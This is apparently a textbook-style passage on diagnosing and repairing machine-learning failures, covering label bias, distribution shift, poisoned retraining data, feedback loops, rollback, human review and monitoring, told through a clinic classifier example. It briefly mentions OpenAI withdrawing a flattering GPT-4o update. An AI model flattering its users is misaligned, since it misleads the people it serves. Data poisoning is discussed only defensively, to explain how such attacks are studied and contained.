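New labels don't fix label bias if they come from the same source as the old ones. Jones and colleagues suggest relabelling the data under one consistent diagnostic policy. They think that correcting biased labels by formula usually requires assumptions about the bias that are too strong to justify. If the labels record the wrong quantity, as when health-care costs were used as a proxy for medical need, relabelling is not enough and the developer has to redefine the target.

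*Access control* helps prevent hostile use by limiting who can query the system, how often they can do so, and who can add to its training data. *Data provenance*, a record of each case's source and date, makes it easier to clean up after an attack. If the clinic's product learned from new cases, the company could remove those the broker had sent and retrain on the rest. Without such a record, it might have to discard everything added since the attack began, and it might not know when that was.

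For off-label use, the clinic can stop running the classifier on older patients, or the company can validate it for them. A test on 400 older patients would measure an accuracy of 75% to within about four points. The test might confirm that the product isn't good enough, and the company would then have to improve it before widening its purpose.

### When the repair doesn't match the fault

Cai and colleagues studied a case in which a well-known repair failed. The task was to classify land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later. The two sets also had different proportions of images from each region of the world. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called *features*, and uses them to classify the image. The repair, Domain Adversarial Neural Networks (DANN), trains the network to produce features that are useful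 for the task but don't reveal whether an image is old or new. It needs labels only for the old images.

The researchers used DISDE, their method for splitting a loss of accuracy into parts, on DANN and on an ordinary model:

| Source of the loss, in percentage points | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Harder cases among the shared features | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Changed relation between features and land use | −0.04 | 5.29 |
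| Features rare in training | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

As its designers intended, DANN cut the loss due to a changed mix of features from 7.44 points to 1.74. But the same features now corresponded to different kinds of land use in old and new images. This caused a loss of 5.29 points, and DANN did no better on the new images than ordinary training. An engineer who monitored only the features would have thought the repair was a success. Such a mismatch can arise when the two sets of images really do differ. If airports are more common in the new images, a network that makes the two sets of features match may have to give some airports the features of another kind of land use.

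Similar methods can remove information about a patient's group instead of an image's date. Jones and colleagues consider them reasonable if a disease only seems more common in one group because of unequal access to care, but not if the difference is real. If the disease looks different in each group for reasons that should not carry over when the model is used, they doubt there is any general fix other than better data.

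Jones and colleagues suspect that such a *presentation disparity* explains a failure on CIFAR-S, a test collection in which researchers had turned some of the photographs grey. Wang and colleagues found in 2020 that adversarial training, the technique behind DANN, worsened results on CIFAR-S because the models could not fully separate colour from the information they needed. Jones and colleagues add that removing colour may have changed how the objects look. This is conjecture, so it is weaker evidence than the satellite study, which measured where the loss came from.

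Experiments by Korycki and Krawczyk showed that retraining on recent data can be harmful if an attacker supplied some of it. In the attacks that imitated a new pattern, the false data made up at most 100 groups of 250 cases, or 2.5% of the shortest stream. Such a small share can matter partly because a detector typically has the new model trained on a short buffer of recent cases. If the buffer holds 1,000 cases, a single group of 250 makes up a quarter of it. However, every system in the comparison kept adapting, so the results don't show how well a model that had stopped learning would have done.

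A model can also spoil its own future training data without an attacker. Suppose 40% of hospital patients with a certain warning sign deteriorate if nobody treats them early. A model learns this and flags them, doctors treat them early, and the rate falls to 10%. An engineer who looks at the new records sees that P(y|x) has fallen from 40% to 10%, which is concept drift by definition, and the usual repair is to retrain on fresh labels. The retrained model gives these patients a risk of 10% and may stop flagging them. If doctors then stop treating them early, the rate rises back to 40%.

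The new labels in this example are accurate, but they describe patients who received treatment because of the model. The developer would need to record who was treated and estimate the risk without treatment, which is difficult if doctors treated nearly everyone with the warning sign. Retraining does less damage when doctors follow the model less often. If they had acted on only half of the flags, 25% of the patients would have deteriorated, and the retrained model might still have flagged them.

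Engineers can choose the wrong repair even for a pipeline fault. If an engineer retrains the clinic's classifier on weight readings that arrive in pounds by mistake, accuracy may recover at first, but it will fall again when somebody corrects the scale.

### Acting before the cause is known

The clinic could have a doctor assess every patient over sixty, starting tomorrow. The classifier makes 190 errors per thousand patients, 15 on younger people and 175 on older ones. If the doctor is right about 90% of the older patients, total errors fall to 85 per thousand. The reduction is the same whether the clinic's patients grew older, the company recruited the wrong patients, the clinic ignored the manual or a broker sent the extra patients. The remedy would fail if the doctor made the same mistakes as the doctors behind the training labels, and it would not help younger patients if a faulty scale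 affected everybody.

Companies often act in this way. Before anyone had settled the cause, Microsoft suspended Tay and OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update.

Such a return to an earlier version, called a *rollback*, works best if a recent change to the system caused the failure. It can undo a bad update, a pipeline fault or a round of training on poisoned data, as long as the earlier version predates the problem. It doesn't help if the failure came from a change in the world, so an older version of the clinic's classifier would be no better with older patients. A rollback can also help identify the cause, because if the failure stops and nothing else changed, the update probably contributed to it.

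Human review can catch errors before anyone knows their cause. Hoffmann describes an Arkansas algorithm that set home care hours for people with disabilities and drastically cut the hours of many whose health had not changed. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculation was incorrect for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Despite repeated complaints, neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. A rule requiring a person to review any large cut for someone with unchanged needs could have limited the harm much earlier.

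However, reviewers need time and the freedom to disagree with the system. Hoffmann cites many crashes in which driver-assistance software returned control to the driver less than a second before impact. She also describes doctors who follow an opioid risk score closely because they fear losing their licences if they seem to prescribe too much. Explaining the system's output to reviewers doesn't reliably help, and some studies have found that it makes people rely on the system more.

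Monitoring doesn't require a diagnosis, but an operator has to choose what to monitor. Roschewitz and colleagues compared monitoring a model's predictions with monitoring the medical images themselves. With 250 mammogram examinations, monitoring predictions detected only 25% of the changes in scanner type, while monitoring images detected at least 80% with every image encoder except an untrained one. For changes in how common a disease was, monitoring predictions worked much better than monitoring images. An operator who doesn't yet know what has gone wrong therefore needs to monitor both.

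### The cost of delay and the cost of a wrong repair

Waiting for a diagnosis does harm every month until the investigation ends, while the expected harm of acting on a guess is the damage from a wrong repair multiplied by the chance that the guess is wrong. Containment reduces the harm from waiting without increasing the expected harm from a wrong guess. If the clinic sees 1,000 patients a month and the investigation takes two months, the classifier makes 380 errors in that time if nothing changes, and there are only 170 if a doctor assesses the older patients. The clinic can then wait until it has found the cause before it makes a lasting repair.

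Containment can do harm, because something has to replace the system. If the clinic's doctor were right about only 70% of the older patients, restricting the classifier would raise the total from 190 errors per thousand to 225. Restrictions on general-purpose models have a similar drawback. Hoffmann points out that safeguards against phishing emails are likely to block some ordinary emails too.

How easily a repair can be reversed also matters. A developer can remove a correction to the outcome frequency in minutes if it turns out to be wrong. They can undo retraining only if somebody has kept the old model and data, and patients the clinic has already sent home may not come back.

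Sometimes both diagnoses lead to the same decision. Suppose a treatment is so safe that the clinic gives it to everyone with a risk above 10%. Patients with positive tests should get it, because their risk is 29.6% under label shift and 66.7% under covariate shift. Patients with negative tests should not, because their risk is 1.2% under label shift and 5.3% under covariate shift. The clinic therefore doesn't have to know which shift occurred. With the earlier threshold of 50%, whether 135 people per thousand get treatment depends on the diagnosis.

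A quick diagnosis makes the choice easier. Roschewitz and colleagues propose an automatic one for images that needs no new labels:

1. Test whether the model's predictions or the images have changed compared with a reference set.
2. If so, estimate the new disease frequency as if the change were label shift, and resample the reference set to match it.
3. Compare the images again. If the difference has disappeared, diagnose label shift.
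4. If it remains, diagnose covariate shift. If the predictions also differed before the resampling but no longer do, diagnose both.

They report that the method distinguishes the three cases accurately on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, using shifts they created by resampling public datasets. The method depends on images containing much more information than a single test result. If the clinic had only the positive and negative test results, the method would mistake the effect of the specialist centre for label shift, because a reference set with 5% ill patients would also have 13.5% positive tests. It also can't diagnose concept drift, which may leave the images unchanged.

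For the clinic, a few labels would be more reliable. Of 40 patients with positive tests, about 12 should be ill under label shift and about 27 under covariate shift. At 1,000 patients a month, the clinic would see 40 positive tests in about nine days, so it has little reason to guess. If the outcome takes years to appear, as with the five-year risk of lung cancer, the clinic can't wait for labels and would have to rely on human review and reversible repairs.
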